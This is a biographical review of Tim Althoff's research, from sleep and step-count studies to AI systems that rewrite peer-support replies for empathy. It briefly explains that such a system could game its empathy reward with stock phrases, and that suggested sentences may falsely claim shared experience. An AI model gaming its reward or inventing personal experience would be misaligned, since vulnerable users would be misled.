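# Tim Althoff: Education, Research and Career

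## From Kaiserslautern to a Stanford doctorate, 2010 to 2018

Tim Althoff is a computer scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle, where he directs the Behavioral Data Science Group. Much of his research uses data that companies or services already hold to study people's health and well-being. His website lists the group's subjects as mental health, misinformation, scientific reproducibility and public health.

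Up to the end of his doctorate, Althoff worked mostly with behavioral data and observational studies. Behavioral data are records that people leave by using phones, apps, search engines and online forums, such as step counts or messages. In an observational study, researchers analyze what people did without assigning anyone to a treatment. Three AI terms matter more for his later work. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding outputs that score well on a chosen measure. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions.

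### Kaiserslautern and Berkeley

Althoff studied at the University of Kaiserslautern in western Germany. From May 2009 he also worked as a student research assistant at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in the same city. His bachelor's thesis, from September 2010, was about how to group a very large image collection so that people can browse it by content.

Althoff's research on images also took him to California. In his master's thesis, *Analysis and Forecasting of Trending Topics in Online Media*, Althoff (2013) mentions a "time abroad" between leaving DFKI in May 2011 and returning in January 2013. Three papers he wrote with Trevor Darrell's computer vision group at the University of California, Berkeley, date from that period. The earliest is a technical report from January 2012, so he had probably joined the group by late 2011. He took no degree there, so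 it was a research visit.

Althoff was first author on one of the three, *Detection Bank* (Althoff, Song and Darrell, 2014, the date of the online copy; the conference was in 2012), which describes a way for software to recognize what kind of event a video shows. The team ran up to 237 object detectors over still frames and counted the hits in each part of the frame. For instance, many candles and balloons but no wedding dress suggest a birthday party. On a collection of 2,025 videos covering 15 kinds of event, adding these counts to two existing methods raised accuracy from about 59 percent to 68.6 percent. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the work.

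Althoff moved from images to human attention with his master's thesis, which he finished in April 2013 under Andreas Dengel and Damian Borth. He followed thousands of trending topics on Twitter, Google and Wikipedia for a year and tried to forecast how many people would open a topic's Wikipedia page. His method found older topics with a similar meaning and based the forecast on their traffic patterns, assuming that similar topics rise and fade in similar ways. The forecasts covered up to 14 days and were off by 19 to 45 percent on average. *Analysis and Forecasting of Trending Topics in Online Media Streams* (Althoff, Borth and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the same project, still gave DFKI's postal address but a Stanford email address for Althoff.

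### Stanford

At Stanford he earned another master's degree and then a doctorate, both in computer science, with Jure Leskovec as his adviser. The University of Washington's *Tim Althoff* profile lists his scholarships from the German National Merit Foundation, the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) and the Fulbright program, as well as an SAP Stanford Graduate Fellowship, which supported his doctorate.

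Althoff (2018) acknowledges several mentors in his dissertation, *Data Science for Human Well-Being*. Dan Jurafsky, who works on language and computation, took him on for his first quarter, and the two published a paper with Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil on which requests for favors succeed. Althoff credits Scott Delp, a bioengineer who directed Stanford's Mobilize Center, with his turn to health. Eric Horvitz invited him to Microsoft Research for an internship, where he also worked with Ryen White. His mentors at Google included Luna Dong and Kevin Murphy, with whom he published a method in 2015 for generating timelines from a database of facts. Leskovec, Delp, Jurafsky and Horvitz served on his thesis committee, and the statistician Trevor Hastie chaired it.

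### What better crisis counselors do

Crisis Text Line is a nonprofit whose counselors answer people in distress by text message. Its conversations suit research well because the text contains the whole exchange. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016), Althoff, Kevin Clark and Leskovec studied 80,885 anonymized conversations that 408 counselors held between November 2013 and November 2014. (Althoff and Clark contributed equally.) After each conversation, the service asked the person whether they felt better, the same or worse, and it received answers for 15,555 conversations, or 19.2 percent.

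To study skill, the authors compared counselors' records rather than single conversations, since even a very good counselor will meet people whom nothing helps that night. From the 113 counselors with enough rated conversations, they took the 40 with the highest success rates and the 40 with the lowest, measuring success as the share of conversations after which the person felt better. The rates ranged from 66.3 to 85.5 percent in the top group and from 42.1 to 58.6 percent in the bottom group.

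The top group does not appear to have done better mainly because it got easier cases. Both groups dealt with a similar mix of problems, took the next person in the queue about 60 percent of the time, and handled just under two conversations at once. Althoff and colleagues then searched for nearly identical opening descriptions of a problem and compared the counselors' replies.

| Reply to a near-identical opening | Top 40 counselors | Bottom 40 counselors |
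|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Checks understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the person for writing | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Uses softening words ("maybe") | 41.4% | 36.8% |

The better counselors' replies were less like everybody else's replies to the same opening, which suggests that counselors shouldn't work from a list of stock phrases. The better counselors also changed their language more when a conversation was going badly. Althoff and his coauthors used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen stage from the words in each message, to divide the conversations into five stages, from introductions to goodbyes. The better counselors spent fewer messages on finding out what the problem was and more on solving it.

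In the conversations that helped, the people texting also began to write more about the future and less about themselves. They were roughly 4 to 5 percent more likely to bring up the future, other people or something positive right after the counselor did.

The habits are correlated with good outcomes but haven't been shown to cause them, which limits how much a trainer could use these findings. Four in five conversations have no rating. The matching was also slightly uneven. People who reached the better counselors wrote slightly longer openings (12.1 words against 10.7), and longer openings went with better results, so some of the advantage may have come from the texters. Using only the counselor's messages from the first 80 percent of a conversation, a model could pick the successful one out of a random pair about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

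The International Medical Informatics Association gave the paper a best paper award for 2016. In it, Althoff and his co-authors had suggested software that offers counselors possible answers as they write, an idea he returned to in his later work on AI for mental health support.

### Typing speed after short nights

Sleep researchers usually measure the effects of tiredness in a laboratory, by keeping volunteers awake and giving them artificial tasks. During his Microsoft internship, Althoff tried measuring these effects through ordinary web searches. *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) used data from 31,793 Americans who had agreed to link their Bing searches to sleep records from a Microsoft wristband. The data covered more than 3 million nights of sleep and 75 million keystrokes and clicks over 18 months. The largest earlier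 study to measure sleep and performance together had 76 participants.

Bing's search box sends a request to the server with every letter typed, so that it can suggest how the query might end. The time between two requests is the time one keystroke took, about a quarter of a second. The study's second measure was the time from a query to the first click on a result.

Tiredness has several sources that are hard to pull apart. Most people get up at about the same hour, so someone who is slow at 11 p.m. may be slow because it is late or because they have been awake for 16 hours. Laboratories separate the two by forcing people onto odd schedules. Althoff and colleagues relied on sheer numbers, since among millions of observations there are plenty of people awake at strange times. They described each keystroke as a sum:

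keystroke time = constant + effect of the key + effect of the hour + effect of time since waking + effect of time in bed + error

Each effect is a list of numbers, such as one for every hour of the day, and the researchers chose the numbers that minimized the total squared error. For clicks, they replaced the key with the result's position on the page and the kind of query.

Keystroke time varied by 18 percent with the hour of the day, by 19 percent with time since waking, and by only 5 percent with time in bed the night before. Typing was fastest after 7 to 7.5 hours in bed. After one night of under six hours, people typed 1.2 percent more slowly over the next day than people with two adequate nights, and they took three nights to return to normal. After two such nights in a row, they typed 4.8 percent more slowly and took six nights to recover.

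Those six nights do not measure how long a body needs to recover, because people who had slept badly twice went on to have another 2.5 short nights on average in the following week, against 0.4 for those who had slept enough. Althoff and his colleagues kept these nights in the data to study what happens in ordinary life. Whatever kept someone up, such as an illness or a deadline, could also have slowed their fingers the next day. Only 6.1 percent of the users were women, so the sample was far from representative of the general population.

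The measure looks sound. Typing speed was lowest around 4 a.m. and varied by 31 percent over the day, close to the 15 to 30 percent that researchers find for simple tasks in the laboratory.

### Activity inequality

The study that drew the most attention, *Large-scale physical activity data reveal worldwide activity inequality* (Althoff, Sosič and colleagues, 2017), came out in *Nature* in July 2017. It used step counts from Argus, an iPhone app made by Azumio, covering 68 million days of walking by 717,527 people in 111 countries. Althoff was lead author and Leskovec senior author. Leskovec told Abate (2017), in *Counting steps via smartphones leads to clues about obesity*, that the journal's reviewers were doubtful at first because the method was so new.

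Earlier surveys had compared how active countries are on average. The authors were after the spread within each country, and they borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Line up a population from the least to the most active person and plot the share of all steps that the bottom 10 percent take, then the bottom 20 percent, and so on. If everyone walks the same amount, the plot is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal. Call the area between the diagonal and the sagging curve A, and the area under the curve B. Then

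Gini = A / (A + B)

If five people walk 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 9,000 steps a day, they take 25,000 in total. The least active person contributes 4 percent of the steps, the bottom two 16 percent, the bottom three 36 percent, and the bottom four 64 percent. The area B under the straight lines joining these points is 0.34. The triangle under the diagonal has an area of 0.5, so A is 0.16 and the Gini coefficient is 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.32. If all five walked 5,000 steps instead, the average would be the same, but the curve would lie on the diagonal, so A and the coefficient would both be zero.

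Real countries fall within a fairly narrow range. Stanford University's *Activity Inequality* page ranks the 46 countries with at least 1,000 users. Hong Kong is the most equal, at 0.222, and Saudi Arabia is the least equal, at 0.325, about the same as the five unequal walkers. The United States is 42nd, at 0.303.

Activity inequality tracked obesity rates across countries more closely than average steps did, accounting for 64 percent of the variation, compared with 47 percent for average steps. Users in the United States and Mexico, for example, averaged nearly the same number of steps a day (4,774 and 4,692), but the United States had higher activity inequality and a higher obesity rate (27.7 percent, against 18.1 percent in Mexico).

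Althoff and colleagues used the individual records to explain why obesity is more common in countries where activity is more unequal. Among people who walk very little, those who walk slightly less are much more likely to be obese, while a difference of a thousand steps hardly matters among people who walk a lot. So if two countries have the same average, the one with the wider spread has more people in the range where obesity rises steeply. Many of these people are women, and the gap between men's and women's steps accounted for 43 percent of the variation in activity inequality.

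Althoff and his co-authors then compared 69 American cities using a published walkability score from 1 to 100. More walkable cities had less activity inequality, and this held among both rich and poor cities. A score 25 points higher, roughly the difference between Sacramento and Oakland, was associated with 868 more steps a day for a 40-year-old woman and 622 more for a man of the same age.

The data could not show that building sidewalks would make people walk more and weigh less, because they were cross-sectional. The study compared different people in different places and did not follow anyone as their surroundings changed. People who like walking may choose to live in Oakland. Obesity may reduce walking, as well as result from too little of it. Diet could also differ between the cities and countries. Comparing places with similar incomes ruled out income as an explanation, but not these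 alternatives. In the study's simulation, helping the least active cut obesity up to four times as much as raising everyone's activity, but this result also treats the link between steps and weight as causal. The sample was limited to iPhone owners interested in their fitness, and a phone left in a locker during a soccer match does not record the player's steps.

The pattern has held up in at least one much denser sample. *Cross-level regional and socioeconomic inequalities in step counts* covered 1,542,536 smartphone users in 951 Japanese municipalities. Municipalities where people walked more on average were more walkable, and steps there were more evenly spread. This was again a comparison between places, but Althoff himself got closer to cause and effect in 2025 with a study of people who moved from one city to another.

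### The dissertation

Althoff submitted his dissertation in August 2018. It combines the three studies with a fourth, led by Takeshi Kurashima, on predicting what users of activity-logging apps will do next and when. In the introduction, Althoff acknowledges that the studies all rely on messy data that did not come from experiments, and he describes the task as turning "scientifically 'weak' data into strong scientific results." In 2019 the dissertation won the SIGKDD Dissertation Award from the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on data mining.

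## The Behavioral Data Science Group, 2019 to 2025

Althoff joined the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering as an assistant professor in January 2019. The school introduced him as a specialist in data science for health and well-being. He had become an associate professor by August 2025, when the university used that title in a news release.

The group he set up there, known as both the Behavioral Data Science Group and the Behavioral Data Science Lab, says it aims to use large behavioral datasets to learn practical things about people's lives, health and happiness. Doctoral students lead many of its papers. Galen Weld works on online communities, Ken Gu on how people and language models analyze data, and Mike Merrill on data from wearable devices. Jina Suh studied web searches during the pandemic, and Ashish Sharma and Inna Lin built AI systems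 for mental health support. Other doctoral students in the group have included Margaret Li, Mickel Liu, Advait Bhat and Deniz Nazarova.

Two federal grants supported much of this work. One was NIH's *Enhancing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Care* grant, which ran from December 2020 to November 2025 with Althoff as principal investigator and paid $745,708 in fiscal 2024. Mental health apps often do well in trials, but most people soon stop using them. The plan was to look for patterns of use among at least 100,000 past users of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and Talkspace, an online therapy company, and then to run randomized trials of ways to keep people engaged.

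The second grant was a CAREER award, which the National Science Foundation gives to promising faculty early in their careers. According to the Allen School's *Super 8* (2023), Althoff's project aims to build a general method for learning from behavioral data. The method is meant to work for people whose data was not used to develop it, and for tasks as different as spotting flu symptoms and personalizing sleep advice, without revealing anyone's identity.

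### News on Reddit and searches in the pandemic

Weld led the group's study of news on Reddit, a site where users post links in topic-based communities and vote each other's posts up or down. For *Political Bias and Factualness in News Sharing* (2021), Weld, Glenski and Althoff collected every public post from January 2015 to August 2019. The posts contained 559 million links, 35 million of them to news outlets that the researchers could rate.

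There were too many articles to read, 35 million in all, so the researchers rated outlets using scores from the independent service Media Bias/Fact Check. They converted its seven bias categories to numbers from -3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right), and its six factualness categories to numbers from 0 (very low) to 5 (very high). Every link to RT, the Russian-funded television network, therefore counted as center right and very low in factualness, whatever the article was about. The ratings agreed closely with a separate list of verified and suspicious outlets.

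A Reddit post's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, and posts with higher scores appear higher on the page and stay there longer. Posts in big communities collect more votes, so the authors divided each score by the average in its community:

normalized score = score of the post / average score in that community

Links to extremely biased or unreliable outlets got about 20 percent fewer upvotes than links to more neutral or factual ones, so voting made them less visible. This was true in both left-leaning and right-leaning communities, though right-leaning communities were 85 percent more accepting of the least factual outlets than other communities.

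Earlier research on Twitter had found that stories that failed a fact-check spread faster than those that passed. Weld and his coauthors suspect that Reddit differs because its users can vote a post down, which Twitter's users couldn't. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison is loose because the Twitter research used ratings of individual stories, while the Reddit study used ratings of outlets.

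The authors also split the political variety of a community's links into two parts:

variance in a community = average variance within each user's links + variance between users' averages

Members differed from each other in the outlets they posted from by about the same amount in left-leaning and right-leaning communities, but the variety within each member's own posts was more than four times as large in right-leaning ones. This doesn't show that members there were more open to the other side, because when right-leaning communities linked to outlets in a neighboring category of bias, 74 percent of those links went to the more biased side, compared with 55 percent in left-leaning communities.

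The paper's most quoted finding is that 109 communities, or 0.5 percent of the total, accounted for 99 percent of the potential views of extremely biased or unreliable news. Weld and colleagues took this as support for Reddit's practice of banning whole communities. The finding is weaker support than it looks, because they estimated views from subscriber counts, and a few huge communities have a large share of the subscribers. Views of Reddit posts in general were even more concentrated. Some of the 109 may be very large communities where unreliable news is a small part of what people post, and banning those would remove a lot of harmless material.

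The paper won a best paper award for outstanding analysis at ICWSM 2021, a conference on the web and social media. According to the Behavioral Data Science Lab's *Publications* page, the conference also gave Althoff and his coauthors David Wadden, Tal August and Qisheng Li an outstanding study design award for a paper on how moderation affects online conversations about mental health.

Suh's pandemic study, written with Althoff and his former Microsoft mentors Eric Horvitz and Ryen White, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2022. It covered 55 billion web searches from 25,150 US ZIP codes. People in poorer ZIP codes looked up health information less than people in richer ones, and people in ZIP codes with more Black or Hispanic residents used unemployment resources more. The study compared ZIP codes, so it can't show which residents searched.

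### How analysts' choices change results

Weld and his coauthors decided, for instance, that "extreme left" is as far from "left" as "left" is from "center left." They tried other scales and got similar results. Any analysis involves dozens of decisions like this, and they can matter a lot. In one well-known experiment, 29 teams used the same data to answer the same question about soccer players and red cards, and came to considerably different conclusions.

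Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, studied how researchers make these decisions. Yang Liu led the study, and Jeffrey Heer is a colleague of Althoff's at Washington. The three interviewed nine researchers, each about one published paper, after going through the paper and its code. They asked what else the researcher could have done at each step, first letting the researcher answer from memory, then offering a checklist, and finally proposing alternatives of their own.

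Researchers most often justified a choice by saying that earlier work had done the same, which made up 33 percent of the reasons given. Statistical or other methodological arguments made up 25 percent. When researchers described trying a second analysis, 45 percent of the cases were attempts to get a better-looking result, and 16 percent were checks on a result they already had. They also left analyses out of their papers. Wanting a cleaner story accounted for 29 percent of the omissions, and pressure from coauthors and the need to keep a paper readable accounted for 31 percent. One second author said that many decisions in the writing "were against my wishes."

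These percentages are based on instances that came up in nine conversations, mostly with junior researchers who volunteered, so they don't measure how common the habits are in science. People may also have kept the most embarrassing cases to themselves.

A multiverse analysis is one remedy. The analyst lists every reasonable option at each step, runs all the combinations and considers the results together. With three ways to treat outliers, four sets of control variables and two statistical models, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 analyses. The conclusion doesn't depend on these choices if all 24 point the same way, but readers should be told if it changes with the treatment of outliers.

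Combinations of analysis decisions multiply quickly, and writing a separate script for each is tedious. Liu, Alex Kale, Althoff and Heer built *Boba* (2020), a tool that lets analysts write the common code once and mark where it could differ. The software generates all the scripts and shows which decisions change the result most. Gu, Eunice Jun and Althoff later worked on how analysts find errors in such collections of scripts, in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022).

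### Language models as data analysts

The group then tested language models on the same problem. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models make the decisions that experts consider justified. Eleven experienced analysts worked independently on 12 datasets, each with a research question. They also judged each other's decisions and some that GPT-4 had proposed. This left 536 accepted decisions about which concepts matter, how to compute them from the data, and which statistical model to use. In the soccer example, an analyst might decide that a player's physique could influence the referee, and then measure it by body mass index.

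Models answered 188 multiple-choice questions and wrote complete analyses. The main score for the analyses combined precision, which is how well a model's decisions matched the experts' list, with coverage, which is how much of the list the model reached in ten attempts.

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A model that repeats one safe analysis might have 60 percent precision and 20 percent coverage, which gives an F1 score of only 30. The best F1 score in the test was 44.8, from a GPT-4o agent that could run code and look at the data before deciding. GPT-4o's code ran 96 percent of the time, so programming wasn't the main obstacle. The models mostly kept to basic analyses. Their coverage was below 13 percent for choosing a statistical model with the right variables, and below 27 percent for computing the variables.

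The score was low partly because a model's sound idea counted as a miss if it wasn't on the experts' list. But the experts rejected most of what GPT-4 proposed, so unusual ideas from the models of that time were often bad.

All the models tested in BLADE are now more than two years old, and newer tests have agents carry out whole studies. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of stock market data, each writing its own code and report. The agents disagreed because they made different choices, of the same kinds that human analysts make. On trading volume, for example, 95 percent of the variance came from whether an agent counted shares or dollars. But the agents tried fewer approaches than human teams had. After they saw the five top-rated reports, much of their disagreement disappeared, largely because they copied those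 reports.

Gao and Xiao had better results when they told agents to look for alternatives. One agent listed the possible choices behind a published paper, a second threw out the invalid ones, a third ran the rest and a fourth checked the work. The agents did this for ten papers from a management journal and reproduced the original estimates in every case. The direction of the findings mostly held up across the valid alternatives, but statistical significance often didn't, and in two papers no valid alternative gave a significant result. Each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. Agents can now do what models did worst in 2024, but the results depend on an AI's view of which choices are valid, and in three of the papers the agent rejected the main choice in the published analysis.

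When analyses take little effort to run, people can also more easily run several and choose the one with the result they want. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues found that the choice of model, and the persona it was told to adopt, could steer AI analysts' conclusions even when the analyses were methodologically sound. An analysis chosen for its result could therefore still pass review.

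### People who moved to another city

Althoff's 2017 study of activity inequality could not establish whether walkable cities make people walk more or attract people who like walking. A randomized experiment would have to assign people to cities. Althoff instead used a natural experiment, which estimates cause and effect by observing people who undergo a change for reasons unrelated to the study, such as moving house.

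Althoff, Boris Ivanovic and colleagues published *Countrywide natural experiment links built environment to physical activity* in *Nature* in August 2025. The paper again used step counts from the Argus app, and Althoff and Ivanovic did the statistical analysis. Among 2.1 million American users between March 2013 and February 2016, the team identified 5,424 people who had moved a total of 7,447 times among 1,609 cities. A move counted only if the person spent at least 14 days in one area and then at least 14 days in another at least 100 kilometers away, which ruled out most holidays and business trips. Requiring 21 or 30 days instead made little difference to the results.

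The researchers compared each person's steps in the 30 days before and after the move, leaving out the five days on either side of it, when people are busy packing and unpacking. Comparing people with themselves means that lasting traits, such as a love of walking, can't explain the difference. The researchers measured walkability with Walk Score, the same 1-to-100 rating as in 2017, which reflects how close shops, schools and parks are and how easy the streets are to walk.

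The 178 people who moved to New York (score 89) from much less walkable places (average 48) went from 5,600 steps a day to 7,000. People who left New York for less walkable places went from 7,000 to 5,600. Across the country, moving to a city that scored at least 49 points higher added about 1,100 steps a day, or 11 minutes of walking, and moving to one that scored at least 49 points lower took away about as many. Changes this large were rare, with only about 180 moves in each direction, but the smaller moves followed the same pattern. A straight line through all the data gives

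change in daily steps = 16.6 × change in Walk Score + 25

so a move to a city that scores 20 points higher would add about 357 steps.

Most of the added steps were part of brisk walks, which do more for health than strolling. Among people whose score rose by at least 49 points, the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week went from 21.5 to 42.5 percent.

However, people choose where they move, and that choice could explain the result. Someone who has decided to get fit might move to a walkable city as part of that plan. Althoff and his coauthors checked for this kind of self-selection in two ways.

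They first looked at moves between cities with similar scores, which were about half of the total. If people who move tend to want to become more active, they should walk more after these moves too, but the average change was somewhere between 76 fewer and 122 more steps a day, a range that includes zero. This fits the 25 in the equation, the expected change when the score stays the same, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

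The other check compared the gains in walking among people who moved to more walkable cities with the losses among those who moved to less walkable ones. If people had picked walkable cities because they wanted to walk, the gains should have been larger than the losses, but they were about equal.

The first check is good evidence against a general burst of motivation after moving. The second is less conclusive, because self-selection could also produce equal and opposite changes if some people move to a walkable city to walk more and others move to the suburbs because they are happy to drive everywhere. Census data make it unlikely that self-selection explains all of the change. Less than 1 percent of Americans who move do so mainly for their health, and at least 77 percent give reasons unrelated to depending less on a car. People who moved to more, less or similarly walkable cities had also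 been about equally active beforehand. The pattern held between cities with similar climates, in every season, and whether people moved to a richer or a poorer city.

The study can't separate walkability from the other things that come with it, such as New York's subway and expensive parking. A single score for a whole city also hides the differences between its neighborhoods, and someone who moves to a walkable city may live in its least walkable neighborhood.

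As in 2017, the data cover only people who had downloaded the app, and only the steps they took while carrying their phones. Those who moved were already more active than those who stayed. The results also come from one country and are about a decade old.

The effect appeared in every age, sex and weight group except women over 50, whose increase was too small to be statistically significant. That doesn't rule out a benefit for them. The authors suggest that caring for relatives, health problems and bus routes designed for commuters may keep older women from walking more, and that these women may need other help, such as walking groups.

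Scientific American's *Your daily steps may depend on your zip code* attributed the extra steps to city design and "not personal motivation," although the study did not measure motivation. Althoff made a more careful claim, telling the University of Washington that how much people walk is "not just a question of motivation." He argued that public infrastructure is worth the investment because it makes walking available to almost everybody.

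To show what such investment might achieve, Althoff and colleagues estimated that 36 million more Americans would get the recommended amount of exercise if every US city were as walkable as Chicago or Philadelphia. This assumes that making a city more walkable would increase its residents' exercise as much as moving to a more walkable city did for app users. The estimate also doesn't show what cities should build, because the walkability score combines nearby shops, short blocks and frequent intersections, and the researchers couldn't determine which of these gets people to walk.

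## Work with Ashish Sharma on AI for mental health support, 2020 to 2026

In his 2016 study of crisis counselors, Althoff suggested software to help them as they write. From 2020, his group built such software for peer support, the emotional help that people without training as therapists give each other online. Ashish Sharma, Althoff's doctoral student until 2024, led most of the papers, and Inna Lin joined the project in its second year. They worked with two clinical researchers, Adam Miner of Stanford's psychiatry department and David Atkins, a professor in the psychiatry department at the University of Washington. Atkins also co-founded Lyssn, a company that makes tools for training therapists and checking their work, and disclosed his stake in it. The messages they used came mostly from TalkLife, the largest online peer support platform.

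### Scoring empathy

The group needed a way to measure empathy before it could help peer supporters show more of it. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), Sharma, Miner and colleagues adapted scales that psychologists had made for face-to-face therapy. They scored three things in each reply, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), for a total of 0 to 6. The table shows their example replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

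| What the reply does | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: expresses warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation: shows an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration: asks about feelings the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

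A reply that only gives advice scores zero.

Eight people, trained over the phone, scored 10,143 replies from TalkLife and Reddit, and a language model learned to reproduce their scores. On TalkLife, the model picked the right level 80 percent of the time for emotional reactions and about 87 percent of the time for interpretation and exploration. Most replies contain no interpretation or exploration, so answering "absent" every time would already be right about 78 percent of the time for interpretation and 73 percent for exploration.

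Sharma and his coauthors then ran the model on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. The average score was 1.09 out of 6. Supporters didn't improve with practice. Over three years, their scores for emotional reactions fell by 36 percent, while their other two scores hardly changed.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that a high score doesn't prove that the person in distress felt understood. They didn't ask the people seeking help, because doing so carries ethical risks, and relied instead on psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes. There was some indirect evidence on TalkLife, where replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations got 45 percent more likes from the people they were written to than replies with none. People were also 79 percent more likely to follow a supporter after a reply that scored at least 1. Replies with strong explorations got 44 percent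 fewer likes but 47 percent more answers. These are correlations, and people may like a reply only to be polite.

### Training a system to rewrite replies

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) then used the empathy scorer as part of the training signal for PARTNER, a system that edits an existing reply. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* describes the system. PARTNER processes two sentences at a time, and at each step it inserts a sentence, replaces one, or stops. It writes the new sentences with a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one example, a person had written that nobody cared about their existence, and a supporter had answered "I feel the same." PARTNER inserted "It's hard to find others who can relate" before that reply.

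Few examples exist of the same reply in a cold and a warm version. The researchers therefore made their own by deleting the empathic sentences from good replies, and trained the model to put them back. Reinforcement learning came next, with this reward:

reward = change in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity

The change in empathy is the 2020 model's score for the new reply minus its score for the old one. Fluency is how natural the text looks to a general language model, and coherence is how well the new sentence fits the ones around it. Specificity is how closely the reply matches the post it answers. Without that last term, a system could collect points by adding "I understand how you feel" to everything. (The weights don't show how important each part is, because the four measures are on different scales.)

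PARTNER raised the empathy score by 1.64 points on average, compared with 0.75 after the first stage of training alone and 1.21 for the best rival system. Some gain was almost guaranteed because training rewarded PARTNER using the same scorer that later tested it. In a more independent check, six graduate students in clinical psychology found PARTNER's replies more empathic and more specific than those of the rival systems, but they preferred rewrites by human experts to PARTNER's 80 to 90 percent of the time.

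The paper won the Best Paper Award at The Web Conference 2021, the only one of 1,736 submissions to do so. Althoff told the Allen School that it was a big step toward "one of the biggest and most meaningful goals in my research."

### The HAILEY trial

PARTNER edited replies by itself. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) presented HAILEY, a writing aid that uses the same technique. In human-AI collaboration, the AI makes suggestions and a person decides what to say. When a supporter clicks on an offer of help, HAILEY suggests sentences to insert or replace, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!". The supporter can accept, edit or ignore each suggestion.

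The researchers recruited 300 TalkLife users between April and September 2021 and randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 without it. Everyone got a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten real posts on a separate site that looked like TalkLife. Nobody in distress received these replies, and the team had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm.

Replies written with HAILEY scored 1.77 on the six-point scale, against 1.48 without it, a gain of 19.6 percent. That figure has the same weakness as PARTNER's, because the rewriting model was trained to score well with the same scorer. A comparison by other TalkLife users is better evidence, and it suggests that HAILEY helped modestly. They found the reply written with AI more empathic 46.9 percent of the time, the human-only reply more empathic 37.4 percent of the time, and the two equal in the remaining cases. These judges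 may have sought support on TalkLife themselves, which brings the test closer to measuring how empathic a reply feels to the person receiving it, but they hadn't written the posts.

People who found it hard to write supportive replies seemed to benefit most. Among the 91 participants who reported this difficulty, the score was 38.9 percent higher with HAILEY than without it, compared with 11.9 percent higher among the others. But participants answered that question after the trial, when using HAILEY could already have changed how hard the task felt. They reported their experience of peer support beforehand, so it is a safer way to divide the group. The score was 33.7 percent higher with HAILEY among the 95 with no such experience and 12.5 percent higher among the rest.

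Helpers might come to depend on suggestions like these. Sharma and colleagues looked at how 116 of the participants had used HAILEY and found that about 22 percent never asked it for help, 16 percent asked every time, and 2.6 percent both asked and used a suggestion every time. Some took an idea and put it in their own words. Most people therefore didn't accept suggestions blindly. About 70 percent of participants said they felt more confident afterward. But the session took 20 minutes on average, and the trial didn't test how well people wrote without HAILEY afterward, so it doesn't show whether months of use would improve or weaken their own skill.

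Some participants disliked HAILEY's tendency to suggest sentences implying that they had been through the same trouble as the person they were answering. The scoring scale may partly explain this, since it gives full marks for describing a similar experience. A supporter who accepts such a sentence without having had the experience tells a vulnerable person something untrue, and the scorer can't detect that.

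### Reframing negative thoughts

The group's next project helped people in distress directly. Cognitive reframing, a standard part of cognitive behavioral therapy, means finding a more helpful way to see a distressing thought. Suppose Maya texts a friend on Monday and has heard nothing by Wednesday. She thinks, "He's sick of me." Therapists call this guess about what someone else thinks "mind reading," one of several common "thinking traps." A reframe might be, "He's often slow to answer when work is busy. I'll call him on Friday." This fits the facts and gives her something to do. A more cheerful thought, such as "Everybody adores me," wouldn't help because she wouldn't believe it.

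In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023), Sharma, Rushton and colleagues asked what makes a reframe good. Coauthors Kevin Rushton and Theresa Nguyen work at Mental Health America, a nonprofit also involved in Althoff's NIH grant. Fifteen therapists and clinical psychology students wrote 600 reframes, two for each of 300 negative thoughts. For each new thought, the system found the five most similar cases in this collection and gave them to the language model GPT-3 as examples.

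The researchers also defined seven qualities of a reframe: whether it addresses a thinking trap, and how rational, positive, empathic, actionable, specific and easy to read it is. They tested these on 2,067 adult visitors to Mental Health America's website. Each visitor described a thought and saw several reframes that differed in one randomly chosen quality. Visitors chose highly empathic versions 39.7 percent of the time and less empathic ones 25.5 percent. They also favored specific versions, but they chose very positive ones only 29.6 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for the least positive. When visitors rated a single reframe instead, they found specific and actionable ones the most helpful and the easiest to remember. The study did not measure clinical outcomes. Sharma's website lists an Outstanding Paper Award for the work from ACL 2023, the main conference on language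 technology.

In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) turned the method into a full exercise on the same website. The user writes down the thought, the situation and the emotion, and rates the emotion's strength from 1 to 10. GPT-3 ranks 13 thinking traps by how likely they are, and the user picks the ones that fit. GPT-3 then offers three reframes, which the user can edit, replace or ask it to make more practical or more supportive.

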